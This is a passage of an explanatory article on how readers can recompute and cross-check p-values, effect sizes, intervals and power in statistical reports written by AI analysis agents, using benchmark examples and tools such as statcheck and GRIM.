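This works only with an exact p-value. In the school's case, "p < 0.05" would fit any d above about 0.52, while "p = 0.024" fits only a d of about 0.60.

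The test statistic would serve just as well as the p-value, which weakens the defense. A report that gave t = 2.32 with 58 degrees of freedom, the effect size and the interval would be at least as easy to check, and readers would have no p-value to compare with 0.05. The p-value's practical advantage is that readers see it in nearly every kind of test, while the test statistic differs from one kind to another.

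Readers also expect an exact p-value. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) presents evalstats, a program that automatically chooses and runs statistical methods for evaluations of AI systems. The program emphasizes intervals and effect sizes, but Arawjo kept p-values because many researchers and publication venues may want them, and users can switch them off. This seems a sensible compromise for AI-generated reports too, because an exact p-value does little harm beside an interval and gives the reader one more number to check.

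### Reports without a p-value

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, which describes how plausible different effects were before anyone saw the data. It then uses the data to calculate a posterior, the updated plausibility of each effect. The analysis usually produces no p-value, and its nearest counterpart to a confidence interval is a 95% credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true effect if the prior and the model are right.

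The prior is the most important element for a Bayesian report to include. With a prior that treats all differences as about equally plausible, the school's 95% credible interval would run from about 0.8 to 11.2 points, the same as its confidence interval. A skeptical analyst might instead use a prior centered on zero with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the same scores would then give an interval from roughly -0.4 to 7.3, which includes zero. Both calculations are correct, but a reader could not check either without knowing the prior.

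APA has a separate list for Bayesian analyses, as Keiso Biblio (2024) notes in a preview of a Japanese book on the standards. A reasonable counterpart to the four elements would be the model, the prior, the size of each group, and the estimate with its credible interval. Most Bayesian software approximates the posterior by random simulation, so a reader also needs to know how many draws the agent used and whether the simulation had converged.

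A report should say how the agent calculated an interval, just as it should name the test behind a p-value. An interval's label can mislead. Arawjo calls all the intervals in evalstats "confidence intervals" for simplicity, but acknowledges that those based on Bayesian methods are technically credible intervals. Arawjo also warns against using bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the data, when a sample is small.

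A purely descriptive report tests nothing, so it cannot meet the four-element standard, even if a reader can check every number in it. If the school asked only how many pupils passed, "70% of the new-program group passed" would be hard to check without the counts. "21 of 30" shows how many passed, the group size and whether anyone is missing. ICMJE asks authors to give absolute numbers along with percentages. For an average, the report should give the number of cases and the standard deviation. It should also define what it counts, including the pass mark, and give the number of missing scores.

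### Guidelines for analyses done by AI

Most guidance on AI in research concerns disclosure. The ICMJE tells authors who used AI to conduct a study to name the tool and version and, where applicable, include the prompts, so that others can replicate the approach. Cambridge University Press wants authors to describe AI analysis in the methods section, as they would analysis done with any other software. The *Checklist for Authors Using AI in Research and Manuscript Writing*, from ISMPP, a society for medical publication professionals, adds the dates of use.

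The GAMER statement, published in 2025, is a reporting guideline for generative AI in medical research. According to the blog Journal Metrics, it was needed because earlier journal policies barred AI tools from being listed as authors but were not designed to specify what researchers must report when a language model processes their data.

These details are useful for describing the tool, but they don't let a reader check any of the numbers. The script the agent ran would be more useful than the prompt, because a model's choices vary from run to run and the script shows exactly what the agent calculated.

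The January 2026 revision of the medical recommendations is more relevant when a reader has nobody to ask. ICMJE (2026) now says all authors should be able to review the data behind their results, and editors may ask which authors had access to the data and took part in the analysis. ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* also makes humans responsible for the accuracy of anything AI helped to produce. An author who had only read an agent's summary would struggle to meet either expectation.

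No guideline yet seems to specify which statistics an analysis done by AI must report. The most developed recent framework, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), covers evaluations of AI systems instead. It examined about 102,000 published test results for AI models. At least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and measure. For the typical test, published sources filled in only 10.7% of the fields in the proposed record.

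Reuel and colleagues argue that people seldom adopt forms they have to complete by hand, so their system fills in what it can from existing records. Filling in a form automatically should be easier for AI-generated reports, because an agent can save each element to a file as it works. VERITAS does this and rejects any results file with missing or unexpected entries.

Such strictness can keep a valid analysis from reaching a verdict. In another run on the IDH hypothesis, the agent wrote a statistically valid analysis but listed tumor grade as a main variable in the results file, while the plan listed it only as an adjustment. VERITAS rejected the file, and the run ended without a verdict after six attempts.

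## What can a reader recompute from the four elements?

A reader can check the p-value of a Student's t-test from the other three elements. The p-values of many other tests also depend on facts that the four elements leave out, such as how many patients died during a study, so a reader can only narrow the p-value down to a range.

Most of the formulas come from meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies, because meta-analysts often have to calculate figures that a paper omitted. Any figure below without a named source is a new calculation from these formulas and the published numbers.

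### Student's t-test

Lakens gives a formula for getting Cohen's d from t. Turned around, it gives t from d and the two group sizes, n₁ and n₂:

t = d × √(n₁ × n₂ / (n₁ + n₂))

With 30 people in each group, the square root is about 3.87, so the school's d of 0.6 gives a t of 2.32. Dividing the 6-point difference by its standard error gives the same answer. To convert t to a p-value, a reader also needs the degrees of freedom, n₁ + n₂ − 2, which is 58 here. In Microsoft Excel, =T.DIST.2T(2.32, 58) returns 0.024.

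Suppose that a report on two other groups of 30 gives a d of 0.5 and a p-value of 0.03. The formula gives a t of 1.94 and a p-value of about 0.058. A d printed as 0.5 could be anything from 0.45 to 0.55, which would give p-values from 0.087 down to 0.037. A p-value that rounds to 0.03 needs a d of at least 0.557, so even allowing for rounding, the two reported figures cannot both come from a two-sided t-test on these groups.

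They could both belong to a one-sided test, because half of 0.058 is 0.029. A mismatch is a reason to ask for clarification, since the agent may have done the arithmetic correctly but left a word such as "one-sided" out of the report.

The number of decimals reported can determine whether a reader notices an error. Suppose again that the school's agent dropped five pupils from one group without saying so, still found a d of 0.60, and reported 30 pupils per group. The true p-value, for groups of 30 and 25, would be 0.031. If the report gives d as 0.60, the p-value for two groups of 30 must be between 0.023 and 0.025, so a reader would notice the mismatch. If it gives d as 0.6, the p-value could be anywhere from 0.015 to 0.037, and a reader would not notice the missing pupils.

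The same check catches a common mix-up between the standard deviation and the standard error of a group's average, which is smaller by a factor of √n. Higgins, Li and Deeks (2024) call this error particularly misleading in *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, a chapter of the handbook that many medical reviewers follow. If the school's agent divided the 6 points by the standard error of 1.83 instead of the standard deviation of 10, it would report a d of 3.29. That d would require a t of 12.7, which is incompatible with a p-value of 0.024.

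If a report gives the difference in points but no d, a reader can still calculate the standard deviation, but has less to check. Higgins and colleagues give the example of a trial with groups of 25 and 22, a difference of 3.8 and a p-value of 0.008. That p-value corresponds to a t of 2.78, so the standard error is 3.8 / 2.78, or 1.37, and the standard deviation is about 4.7. The reader can't check this result against the four elements, because any p-value would give some standard deviation, and can only judge whether 4.7 is believable for that measurement. The method also needs an exact p-value. If the report gives only "p < 0.05," Higgins and colleagues suggest cautiously assuming that p is 0.05, but they suggest no substitute value for "not significant."

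### Welch's t-test

The VERITAS paper reports a d of -6.15 for its heart comparison, which used Welch's test on two groups of 30. The formula above gives a t of -23.82, and Stoffl and colleagues report -23.83, a difference within rounding error. The formula works here because Welch's t and Student's t are identical when the groups are the same size.

The p-values are not identical, because Welch's test uses fewer degrees of freedom when the spreads differ. If a and b are each group's squared standard deviation divided by its size, then

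degrees of freedom = (a + b)² / (a² / (n₁ − 1) + b² / (n₂ − 1))

The standard deviations of 8.2 and 5.3 points give the printed 49.6 degrees of freedom. A reader with only the four elements wouldn't have the standard deviations, and would know only that the degrees of freedom lie between 29, one less than the size of the smaller group, and 58, the value for Student's test. The p-value could then be anywhere from about 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻³¹. The printed p-value is 7.33 × 10⁻²⁹, and the printed t and degrees of freedom give about 8 × 10⁻²⁹.

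The range spans eleven orders of magnitude only because the result is so extreme. For a d of 0.5 in the same two groups, the p-value would have to lie between 0.058 and 0.063, which is narrow enough to show that the 0.03 in the earlier example is wrong.

Groups of different sizes are a much bigger problem, because then the spreads affect Welch's t itself. Take the earlier example of a 6-point difference between 50 pupils on the new program and 10 on the old one, for which Student's test gives a p-value of 0.09. With Welch's test, the answer depends on which group is more spread out:

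| Standard deviation, group of 50 | Standard deviation, group of 10 | d | Welch's t | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | 5 | 0.6 | 2.75 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.6 | 1.73 | 0.11 |
| 8.8 | 15 | 0.6 | 1.22 | 0.25 |

All three reports would contain the same test type, group sizes and effect size. A reader could tell the reports apart if they also included both standard deviations, which an agent has to calculate anyway.

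A confidence interval also helps if the reader knows how the agent calculated it. The interval in the heart example was slightly too narrow, even allowing for rounding. Half its width is 3.5 points, which is at most 1.99 standard errors when it should be 2.01. Higgins and colleagues say that intervals for groups of fewer than about 60 should use the slightly larger multipliers of the t distribution. A reader who assumed that the agent had done this would divide 3.5 by 2.01 to get the standard error, calculate a t of -24.5 from it, and wrongly suspect the printed t instead of the interval.

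### One dataset, several effect sizes

Stoffl and colleagues tested the heart hypothesis 100 times with the version of VERITAS built on smaller, openly available models, giving it the same 60 people to analyze each time. In the 95 runs that succeeded, the median effect size was -6.15, but the middle half of the effect sizes ran from -6.26 to -1.00. The median p-value was 7.3 × 10⁻²⁹, and the middle half of the p-values ran from 7.3 × 10⁻²⁹ to 3.0 × 10⁻¹¹.

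The -6.26 is probably Cohen's d computed with a different version of the standard deviation. The usual version divides the sum of the squared deviations by one less than the number of people, and the other divides it by the number of people. With two groups of 30, using the second version multiplies d by √(30/29), which turns -6.15 into -6.26. The standard deviation function in NumPy, a widely used Python library, uses the second version by default.

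The -1.00 is a different measure. It fits a rank-biserial correlation, the effect size that VERITAS uses with the Mann-Whitney test, a rank-based alternative to the t-test. The calculation pairs every patient with every healthy person, which makes 900 pairs here. The correlation is the share of pairs in which the patient has the higher value minus the share in which the patient has the lower one. A value of -1.00 means that every patient's heart pumped out a smaller share of its blood than every healthy person's.

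If there are few ties, the correlation r and the group sizes determine the test statistic z, which a reader can look up on a normal curve:

z = r × √(3 × n₁ × n₂ / (n₁ + n₂ + 1))

For an r of -1.00 and groups of 30, z is -6.65 and the p-value is 2.9 × 10⁻¹¹. The remaining difference from the printed p-value comes from the continuity correction, a small adjustment for approximating a count of pairs with a smooth curve. SciPy, a statistics library available to VERITAS's agents, applies this correction by default, and the corrected formula gives the printed value of 3.0 × 10⁻¹¹. The paper lists effect sizes and p-values separately, so this r and p-value may come from different runs, but the close match makes it very likely that they come from the same one.

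Naming the test is not always enough to recompute the p-value, either. An exact Mann-Whitney test, which counts the possible orderings of the 60 people instead of using a curve, gives 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁷ for the same data. SciPy 1.5.1 returned half the two-sided p-value if an agent did not choose between a one-sided and a two-sided test. These differences don't affect a conclusion about hearts, but a factor of two could matter in a borderline result.

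Two other versions of d are common. Hedges' g multiplies d by 1 − 3 / (4(n₁ + n₂) − 9) to correct a slight upward bias in small samples. Glass's delta divides the mean difference by the standard deviation of only one group, and Lakens recommends it when the groups' standard deviations differ substantially. The table shows what would happen if a report labeled each of these only "effect size" and a reader took it for Cohen's d.

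| Effect size for the heart data | Value | t if read as Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's d | -6.15 | -23.8 |
| Cohen's d, dividing by the number of people | -6.26 | -24.2 |
| Hedges' g | -6.07 | -23.5 |
| Glass's delta, using the healthy group's spread | -8.0 | -31 |
| Rank-biserial correlation | -1.00 | -3.9 |

The first three are close enough that confusing them would rarely mislead anyone, at least with groups this large. With 10 people per group, the two versions of Cohen's d differ by about 5%. The rank-biserial correlation is more likely to mislead, because -1.00 is also a plausible Cohen's d. A reader who mistook it for Cohen's d would expect a p-value of about 0.0003 and might accuse a correct report of exaggerating its evidence.

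Once the reader knows the measure, they can also use the formula to find a missing number. For the hypothesis about brain tumors without the IDH mutation, Stoffl and colleagues give a rank-biserial correlation of 0.71, a p-value of 9.67 × 10⁻²⁹ and a total of 495 tumors. That p-value corresponds to a z of 11.1, so the two group sizes must multiply to about 40,600. Since they also add up to 495, they must be about 104 and 391. In their other hypotheses, Stoffl and colleagues mention 46 tumors with the mutation in grade 2 and 28 in grade 4. The other 30 of the 104 would have to be among the 43 grade 3 tumors, which is possible. The estimate could be off if many tumors had no enhancing region, since these would tie at zero.

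### Survival

In another VERITAS example, the agent tested whether patients with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumor, live longer if the tumor has methylation, a chemical modification, at the MGMT gene. The agent used a Cox model, which compares death rates over time, and adjusted for age and how much of the tumor surgeons had removed. It reported a hazard ratio of 0.712 with a 95% interval from 0.532 to 0.954 and a p-value of 0.023. There were 273 patients with methylation and 105 without.

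Ratios need logarithms. On an ordinary scale the interval looks lopsided, since its midpoint is 0.743, but on a logarithmic scale the midpoint is 0.712, as it should be. Tierney, Burdett and Fisher (2025), in *Practical methods for incorporating summary time-to-event data into meta-analysis*, explain how to recover the precision of a hazard ratio from its interval. In terms of the standard error, the formula is

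standard error = (ln(upper limit) − ln(lower limit)) / (2 × 1.96)

This gives a standard error of 0.149. The logarithm of 0.712 is -0.340, and dividing it by the standard error gives a z of -2.28 and a p-value of 0.023. The hazard ratio, the interval and the p-value all agree.

With only the four elements, there is no interval to start from. The group sizes might seem to be a substitute, but in a survival study the precision depends mainly on how many people died. Someone who was still alive when the study ended adds much less information. Tierney and colleagues give an approximation that uses the total number of deaths and each group's share of the patients:

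standard error ≈ 1 / √(deaths × share₁ × share₂)

In the MGMT analysis, 217 of the 378 patients died. Putting 217 in the formula gives a standard error of 0.152 and a p-value of 0.025, close to the printed 0.023 even though the formula ignores the adjustment for age and surgery. A reader who mistakenly used 378 would get a standard error of 0.115 and a p-value of 0.003, and would conclude that the agent had understated its evidence. The 0.003 is still useful as a rough lower limit on the p-value, because no more than 378 patients can have died.

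Such approximations can agree closely. Tierney and colleagues estimate the precision of a bladder cancer trial with 976 patients and 485 deaths in four ways, using the interval, the deaths in each group, the total deaths and the p-value in turn. Converted to standard errors, all four estimates lie between 0.091 and 0.092. The trial had nearly equal groups and reported an unadjusted comparison, so the approximations may be less close for a complicated Cox model.

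A reader can also estimate the number of deaths from the hazard ratio and p-value. A hazard ratio of 0.712 with a p-value of 0.023 implies about 223 deaths, only 6 more than the actual number. This check can reveal a p-value copied from the wrong place. The MGMT output also contains a p-value of 0.013 from a log-rank test, which compares the groups' survival without adjusting for anything. If the agent had printed that p-value beside the adjusted hazard ratio, the implied number of deaths would have been about 267.

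Stoffl and colleagues also repeated this analysis 100 times, and 68 runs succeeded. The median effect size was 0.99 and the median p-value was 0.050. If both values came from the same run, they would imply roughly 190,000 deaths, so they must describe different runs. A report that summarizes many runs by their medians can therefore fail a consistency check even if every run was sound.

The MGMT output also reports 54.25 "events per variable." Dividing the 217 events by that figure gives exactly 4, but the description mentions only three variables: methylation, age and the extent of surgery. Surgery has three categories (a biopsy, partial removal and complete removal), so a reader can infer that the model probably used two terms for it. A second analyst who coded surgery as complete or incomplete would fit a slightly different model.

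A reader can't tell from these calculations which group did better. A hazard ratio of 0.712 for methylated tumors is the same result as one of 1.404 for unmethylated tumors, with the same p-value. The sign of d also depends on which average the agent subtracted from the other. VERITAS checks the direction of a group difference against the two averages and ignores the sign of the effect size. This rule is sensible for human readers too.

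### Effect sizes that leave the p-value open

A survival analysis is not the only case in which a complete report can lack a number that the reader needs.

If the school tested the same 30 pupils before and after the new program, the analyst would use a paired t-test. Suppose the average rose by 6 points and the standard deviation was 10 both times. The p-value would also depend on the correlation between the pupils' before and after scores. It would be about 0.003 if the correlation were 0.5 and about 0.000015 if it were 0.8. Hirji and Fagerland (2011), in *Calculating unreported confidence intervals for paired data*, point out that papers usually summarize paired studies in the same way as unpaired ones, so a reader cannot calculate the standard error directly. The reader can work it out from the p-value, but then can no longer use the p-value as a check.

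Another effect size for paired data, d_z, is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes. Since t is d_z × √n, a reader can check the p-value from d_z and the number of pupils. If a report gives only "d = 0.6", the reader can't tell which effect size it is.

Comparisons of percentages have a similar gap. Suppose the pass rate is 20 percentage points higher in one group of 30 than in another. With 21 and 15 passes, a chi-squared test gives a p-value of 0.11. With 29 and 23 passes, it gives 0.023, because percentages near 100 vary less by chance. The correction from the kick-scooter example raises the 0.023 to 0.058, above the usual threshold of 0.05. A reader who has the four counts can calculate the p-value with and without the correction and see which version the agent used.

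In a regression, a reader can check almost nothing without an interval or a standard error. The runs that adjusted for tumor grade reported a coefficient of -0.137 and a p-value of 0.593. Together these imply a standard error of about 0.256, but a reader can't confirm that from the group sizes, because the standard error also depends on how the other variables in the model relate to the mutation. A reader can instead check both figures against the printed interval, from -0.643 to 0.368. Its midpoint is -0.1375 and its width implies a standard error of 0.257, so the figures agree, even though the analysis was the wrong one for the hypothesis.

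Correlations are much easier to recompute from because there is only one group. Its size n and the correlation r give t = r × √((n − 2) / (1 − r²)), and t and n give the p-value. A correlation of 0.3 has a p-value of 0.11 in 30 people and about 0.0002 in 150.

### Refuted or underpowered

When a result is not significant, power is often the most useful thing to calculate. One VERITAS hypothesis was that lower-grade brain tumors missing parts of two particular chromosomes have a smaller share of contrast-enhancing tissue than other lower-grade brain tumors. Only 13 tumors were missing those parts, and 86 were not. The benchmark's reference analysis found no significant difference.

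To calculate power, a reader first chooses the smallest effect that would matter, d₀, and works out the t that such an effect would produce on average:

expected t = d₀ × √(n₁ × n₂ / (n₁ + n₂))

If the true effect is medium-sized (d₀ = 0.5), the expected t is 1.68, but with 97 degrees of freedom t must reach 1.98 to be significant. The test would therefore miss such an effect more often than not, and Stoffl and colleagues give the power as 0.38. Their formula is for a t-test, whereas the planned test was Mann-Whitney, but this substitution usually makes little difference.

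Because the groups are so unequal in size, these 99 tumors provide only about as much information as two groups of 23 each. More tumors of the common kind would hardly help, since even an unlimited number would raise the power only to about 0.44. Reaching 0.80 with 86 common tumors would require about 51 rare ones.

Stoffl and colleagues label this result "underpowered" rather than "refuted" because the power was below 0.80 and the study could easily have missed a real effect. Summarizing it as "we found no effect" would be misleading. A significant effect in the opposite direction counts as "refuted" whatever the power.

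The d₀ must be an effect someone would care about, not the one the study observed. With the observed effect in the formula, the expected t equals the observed t. If the result was not significant, that t is below the threshold, so the calculated power is about one half or less. Almost every null result would then appear underpowered, however large the study.

The choice of d₀ can decide the label. Another hypothesis was that patients with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle, have a smaller left ventricle when it is full than healthy people do. With 30 people in each group, the benchmark uses a d₀ of 0.8, which gives a power of 0.86, and labels the hypothesis refuted. But both versions of VERITAS most often answered "inconclusive," because their instructions required the agents to plan with a d₀ of 0.5, which gives a power of only 0.478, and to answer "inconclusive"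 when a result was neither significant nor adequately powered.

Even with an agreed d₀, power is a rather blunt way to decide that a claim is refuted. Suppose that two groups of 30 show a d of 0.45, with a p-value of 0.087. With a d₀ of 0.8 the power is 0.86, so the rule would label the hypothesis refuted. But a reader can calculate an approximate 95% interval for d from the same numbers:

d ± critical t × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

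The 95% interval runs from about -0.07 to 0.97, so the data are still compatible with the effect they supposedly refute. An equivalence test would avoid this mistake. It checks whether the 90% interval lies entirely between -0.8 and 0.8, and here it fails because the interval reaches 0.88. Stoffl and colleagues name equivalence testing as the forerunner of their labels, but their rule uses only power. A reader with the four elements can compute the interval with no more work than power, and it gives a better answer. In the study with 13 and 86 tumors, even an observed difference of zero would have left an interval from -0.59 to 0.59, which does not rule out a medium effect in either direction.

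To calculate the power of a survival study, a reader again needs the number of deaths. Stoffl and colleagues give a power formula in which the expected z is the logarithm of the smallest important hazard ratio divided by the standard error from the deaths formula above. The powers printed in the paper match the t-test formula with a d₀ of 0.5 and the number of patients, not this formula.

| Survival comparison in grade 4 tumors | Patients per group | Deaths | Printed power | Power from the deaths formula, for a hazard ratio of 1.5 |
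|---|---|---|---|---|
| With and without the IDH mutation | 28 and 367 | 228 | 0.72 | 0.35 |
| With and without MGMT methylation | 273 and 105 | 217 | Above 0.99 | 0.76 |
| Men and women | 238 and 157 | 228 | Above 0.99 | 0.85 |

The difference doesn't change any of these three labels. The first two comparisons were significant, so their labels didn't depend on power, and a power of 0.85 is still enough for the third to count as refuted. But Stoffl and colleagues describe the first as a borderline case, and a study with a 35% chance of detecting its target effect isn't borderline. A reader could find this discrepancy only because the paper reports the number of deaths as well as the number of patients.

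### What each test needs

The table assumes that the report names its effect size and gives an exact p-value.

| Test and effect size | What the four elements determine | What they only bound | What closes the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's t-test, Cohen's d | t, the p-value, and power for a chosen effect | Nothing, apart from rounding | A second decimal for d |
| Welch's t-test, equal groups, Cohen's d | t | The p-value, usually narrowly | Both standard deviations, or the degrees of freedom |
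| Welch's t-test, unequal groups, Cohen's d | Neither t nor a separate p-value | The p-value, often very loosely | Both standard deviations |
| Mann-Whitney test, rank-biserial correlation | z and an approximate p-value, if ties are few | The p-value, if ties are many | The number of ties, and whether the test was exact |
| Paired t-test, d from the ordinary spread | The standard error in units of that spread, but only by using up the p-value | Little | The standard deviation of the changes |
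| Correlation, r | t, the p-value, and power for a chosen correlation | Nothing, apart from rounding | A second decimal for r |
| Chi-squared test, difference in percentages | No separate p-value | The p-value: for 20 points and groups of 30, from 0.01 to 0.12 without a correction | The four counts, and whether the test used a correction |
| Log-rank test or Cox model, hazard ratio | The approximate number of deaths, but only by using up the p-value | The p-value, from below | The number of deaths, or a confidence interval |
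| Regression, coefficient | The standard error, but only by using up the p-value | Little | A confidence interval, or the standard error |

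## What do automatic checks of reported numbers find?

A reader can recalculate one report's numbers by hand, but doing this for a thousand papers would take too long. In the mid-2010s, psychologists worried about errors in their field's journals began using two quicker checks. The statcheck program recalculates p-values, and the GRIM test uses simple arithmetic to find impossible averages. Each found errors in about half of the papers it could test.

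### How statcheck works

statcheck is a free program for the statistical language R. Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, describe its steps. It converts an article to plain text and searches for results in the APA's format, such as "t(58) = 2.32, p = .024", where the number in brackets is the degrees of freedom. It then calculates a two-sided p-value from the test statistic and the degrees of freedom, and compares it with the printed one.

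*statcheck a spellchecker for statistics* (Nuijten, 2018) gives the example "t(58) = 1.91, p < .05". The recalculated p-value is .06, so statcheck flags an inconsistency. It counts as a gross inconsistency because the reported result is significant and the recalculated one is not. If the school's report gave t(58) = 2.32 with a p-value of .004, the inconsistency would be ordinary, since .004 and the correct value of .024 are both below .05.

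Statcheck allows for rounding. It accepts "t(28) = 2.0, p < .05", even though the recalculated p-value is 0.055, because a t printed as 2.0 could be anything from 1.95 to 2.05, which gives p-values from 0.061 down to 0.0498. This tolerance can let a misleading claim through. The program's manual, *What statcheck Can and Cannot Do*, gives the example of a "significant difference" reported with t(99) = 1.95 and p = .05. The p-value is .054, which isn't significant, but it rounds correctly to .05 and passes.

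If a mismatched p-value would be correct for a one-sided test, statcheck can also accept it when the article contains "one-sided", "one-tailed" or "directional" anywhere, even if the word refers to a different test.

Nuijten and colleagues ran the program on 30,717 psychology articles and found 258,105 p-values in 16,695 of them. Of those 16,695 articles, 49.6% had at least one inconsistency and 12.9% had a gross one. Of the individual p-values, 9.7% were inconsistent and 1.4% were grossly inconsistent. An article with many tests has more chances to contain an error, so the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* had the highest share of articles with an inconsistency but one of the lowest error rates per p-value.

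Gross inconsistencies were more common among p-values reported as significant (1.56%) than among those reported as nonsignificant (0.97%). Some authors may have rounded a p-value down to get below 0.05. Others may have checked significant results less carefully, or journals may have been more likely to publish papers whose errors produced significance. The data can't separate these explanations, and Nuijten thinks most of the inconsistencies were innocent copying mistakes.

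### Impossible averages

GRIM, short for granularity-related inconsistency of means, needs only an average and a sample size. If each of 30 pupils gets a whole number of points, their total is also a whole number. Suppose the school's report gave the new-program group's average as 74.02. Multiplying by 30 gives 2,220.6 points. The nearest whole totals, 2,220 and 2,221, give averages of 74.00 and 74.03, so no set of 30 whole-number scores can average 74.02.

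With 30 pupils, only 30 of the 100 possible two-decimal endings can occur, so an average with made-up decimals has about a 70% chance of failing. GRIM can also detect missing pupils. If the agent left out five of the 30 without reporting it and averaged the other 25, the decimals would be a multiple of .04. Only five of those 25 endings (.00, .20, .40, .60 and .80) are also possible with 30 pupils, so the average would fail about four times in five.

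GRIM works only for small samples of whole-number data. *Using AI-Powered Data Extraction to Improve Reproducibility in Scientific Literature* (Pleunes, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, states that for an average printed to two decimals, the number of people multiplied by the number of questions averaged for each person must be below 100. The school's averages of 74 and 68 would pass automatically because they are printed without decimals. GRIM could not test the averages in the VERITAS heart example, because the share of blood that a heart pumps out is not a whole number.

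*The GRIM Test* (Brown and Heathers, 2017) examined 260 recent psychology articles and could test 71, of which 36 appeared to contain at least one impossible average and 16 contained several. Brown and Heathers requested the data behind 21 articles and received 9 datasets. Each of the nine confirmed at least one reporting error, and three of the articles needed extensive corrections. In one case, the data also showed that some averages they had thought impossible were correct, because each combined several questions.

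GRIMMER, which Jordan Anaya devised a few months later, applies the same idea to standard deviations, as Allard explains. It would not help with the school's scores, because with 30 pupils and a standard deviation near 10, every two-decimal value is possible. If the pupils had instead rated the program on a five-point scale, with a standard deviation near 1, only about three in ten two-decimal values would be possible.

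### The dispute over false alarms

In 2016, thousands of statcheck reports appeared on PubPeer, a website where people comment on published research. The German Psychological Society (DGP, 2016) objected, arguing that authors should have a chance to check a possible error that statcheck flags before anyone publishes it.

In *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm* (2016), the psychologist Thomas Schmidt found that statcheck raises false alarms because it can't handle corrected p-values. A researcher who runs three tests may multiply each p-value by three to allow for the extra chances of a false positive. A p-value of 0.01 then becomes 0.03, which no longer matches the reported t statistic, so statcheck flags it. Böschen points out in *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker* (2024) that statcheck also confirms a p-value as consistent when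 the researcher should have corrected it but didn't.

Nuijten's team replied in 2017. *The validity of the tool "statcheck" in discovering statistical reporting inconsistencies* compared statcheck with human coders and found that it classified 96.2% to 99.9% of results correctly, depending on the settings and the definition of an error. The team accepted that corrections were more common than it had first estimated, but concluded that they did not explain the high error rates in psychology. In the articles it checked for corrections, 97 of 798 inconsistencies were associated with a correction.

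In a comment under Nuijten's article, Schmidt replied that accuracy was the wrong measure. About 95% of the results were consistent, so a program that never flagged anything would have been right about 95% of the time. By his count, only 29 of statcheck's 48 flags (60%) were correct. It caught about 52% of the errors if an estimate for results it could not read is included.

The 60% depends on what counts as an error. Pleunes sorts 18 of the 19 false alarms into two groups. Seven were p-values printed as ".000", although a p-value can't be exactly zero. The other 11 were results with a corrected p-value but uncorrected degrees of freedom. If these 18 count as reporting errors, 47 of the 48 flags were right. (Pleunes also found that the validity study had misprinted the number of remaining false alarms as 5 instead of 1, and its authors corrected it.) The stricter definition suits a reader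 who wants to verify a report, because the printed numbers are inconsistent in all 18 cases. But it would be unfair to treat those flags as evidence that an author got the statistics wrong.

In the validity study, statcheck detected only 685 of 1,120 results, or 61%. An earlier comparison by Nuijten and colleagues found that it missed results mainly because they were in tables or because another number stood between the test statistic and the p-value. Böschen tried 187 short strings of text and found that a semicolon instead of a comma, or square brackets instead of round ones, was enough to make statcheck miss a result. The program also misread some results that it did find. When Böschen used each letter of the alphabet, in upper and lower case, as the name of a test, statcheck treated 43 of the 52 as chi-squared tests, including U, the usual symbol for the Mann-Whitney test.

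Statcheck appears to help where authors already follow its format, so Böschen's conclusion that nobody should use it to look for errors seems too strong. Nuijten and Wicherts (2024), in *Implementing statcheck during peer review is related to a steep decline*, studied more than 7,000 articles from two journals that had added statcheck to peer review and two similar journals that had not. Inconsistencies fell considerably more steeply in the journals that used it. The journals had chosen whether to adopt the program, so other changes may have contributed.

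### Extraction by language models

A language model can recognize a result in almost any format. Pleunes built a version of statcheck in which GPT-4o-mini reads an article in 500-word pieces and lists each test's type, statistic, degrees of freedom and p-value. Python code then recalculates each p-value, so the model doesn't need to calculate any.

Pleunes ran the script three times on each of 40 psychology articles and kept the most frequent output. The script found 805 of the 869 results that human coders had listed. Of the 64 it missed, 51 should not have been on the list, mostly because the article gave no p-value. Excluding those 51, the script found 98.4% of the listed results. It also found five results that the coders had overlooked. The three runs cost about two cents per article.

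The original program's 61% is not directly comparable with the script's rate, because Pleunes excluded eight articles with results in tables that were missing from the web version. But even if the script had missed every result in those articles, it would have found 72% of the full set. By the stricter definition of an error, 60 of the script's 64 flags were correct. Three of the four false alarms occurred because the model misread a sign such as "<", which the original program's fixed search patterns are less likely to do.

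The same approach worked badly for GRIM, even with the larger GPT-4o. In 30 articles with averages that GRIM could test, the script flagged 104 averages as impossible. Only 20 of those were among the 61 that Brown and Heathers had marked, so the script found about a third of theirs. It also flagged 13 averages in ten articles that had none GRIM could test. Brown and Heathers' notes were incomplete, so a few of the extra flags may have been right.

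A t-value, its degrees of freedom and its p-value usually appear together, but an average, its sample size and the fact that the scores are whole numbers may each be in a different part of the article. The model often matched an average with the wrong sample size or applied GRIM to data that were not whole numbers. Both models are well behind current ones, which would probably be better at connecting distant parts of an article.

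### Consistency checks on AI reports

The program statcheck can't check a report that contains only the four elements, because it needs the test statistic and the degrees of freedom. It then prints a message that it found no results, which a hurried reader could mistake for a pass. Adding the two numbers may not be enough, because statcheck would miss "t(58) = 2.32, d = 0.60, p = .024", where the effect size comes between the test statistic and the p-value. It could read the result if d came last.

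A system's builders can fix this with one line of instructions. Better still, the agent can save each number under a label in a results file, as VERITAS does. A program could then read the file directly and, for tests where the four elements are enough, recalculate the p-value from the effect size and group sizes.

A perfectly formatted report can pass automatic checks and still contain serious errors. The table covers the case where the school's report gives t, the degrees of freedom and both averages to two decimals.

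| Problem in the school's report | statcheck | GRIM |
|---|---|---|
| The agent copied the p-value as .004 instead of .024 | Flags it | Passes |
| The agent dropped five pupils but reported 30 per group, with the software's t, degrees of freedom and p-value | Passes | Fails about four times in five |
| The agent chose an unsuitable test and ran it correctly | Passes | Passes |
| The agent made up all 60 scores | Passes | Passes |

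Statcheck is best at catching copying mistakes, which agents may make less often than people do. In the ophthalmology study and on P-Bench, most errors were in choices such as which data to include or which method to use, so statcheck would probably have missed most of them.

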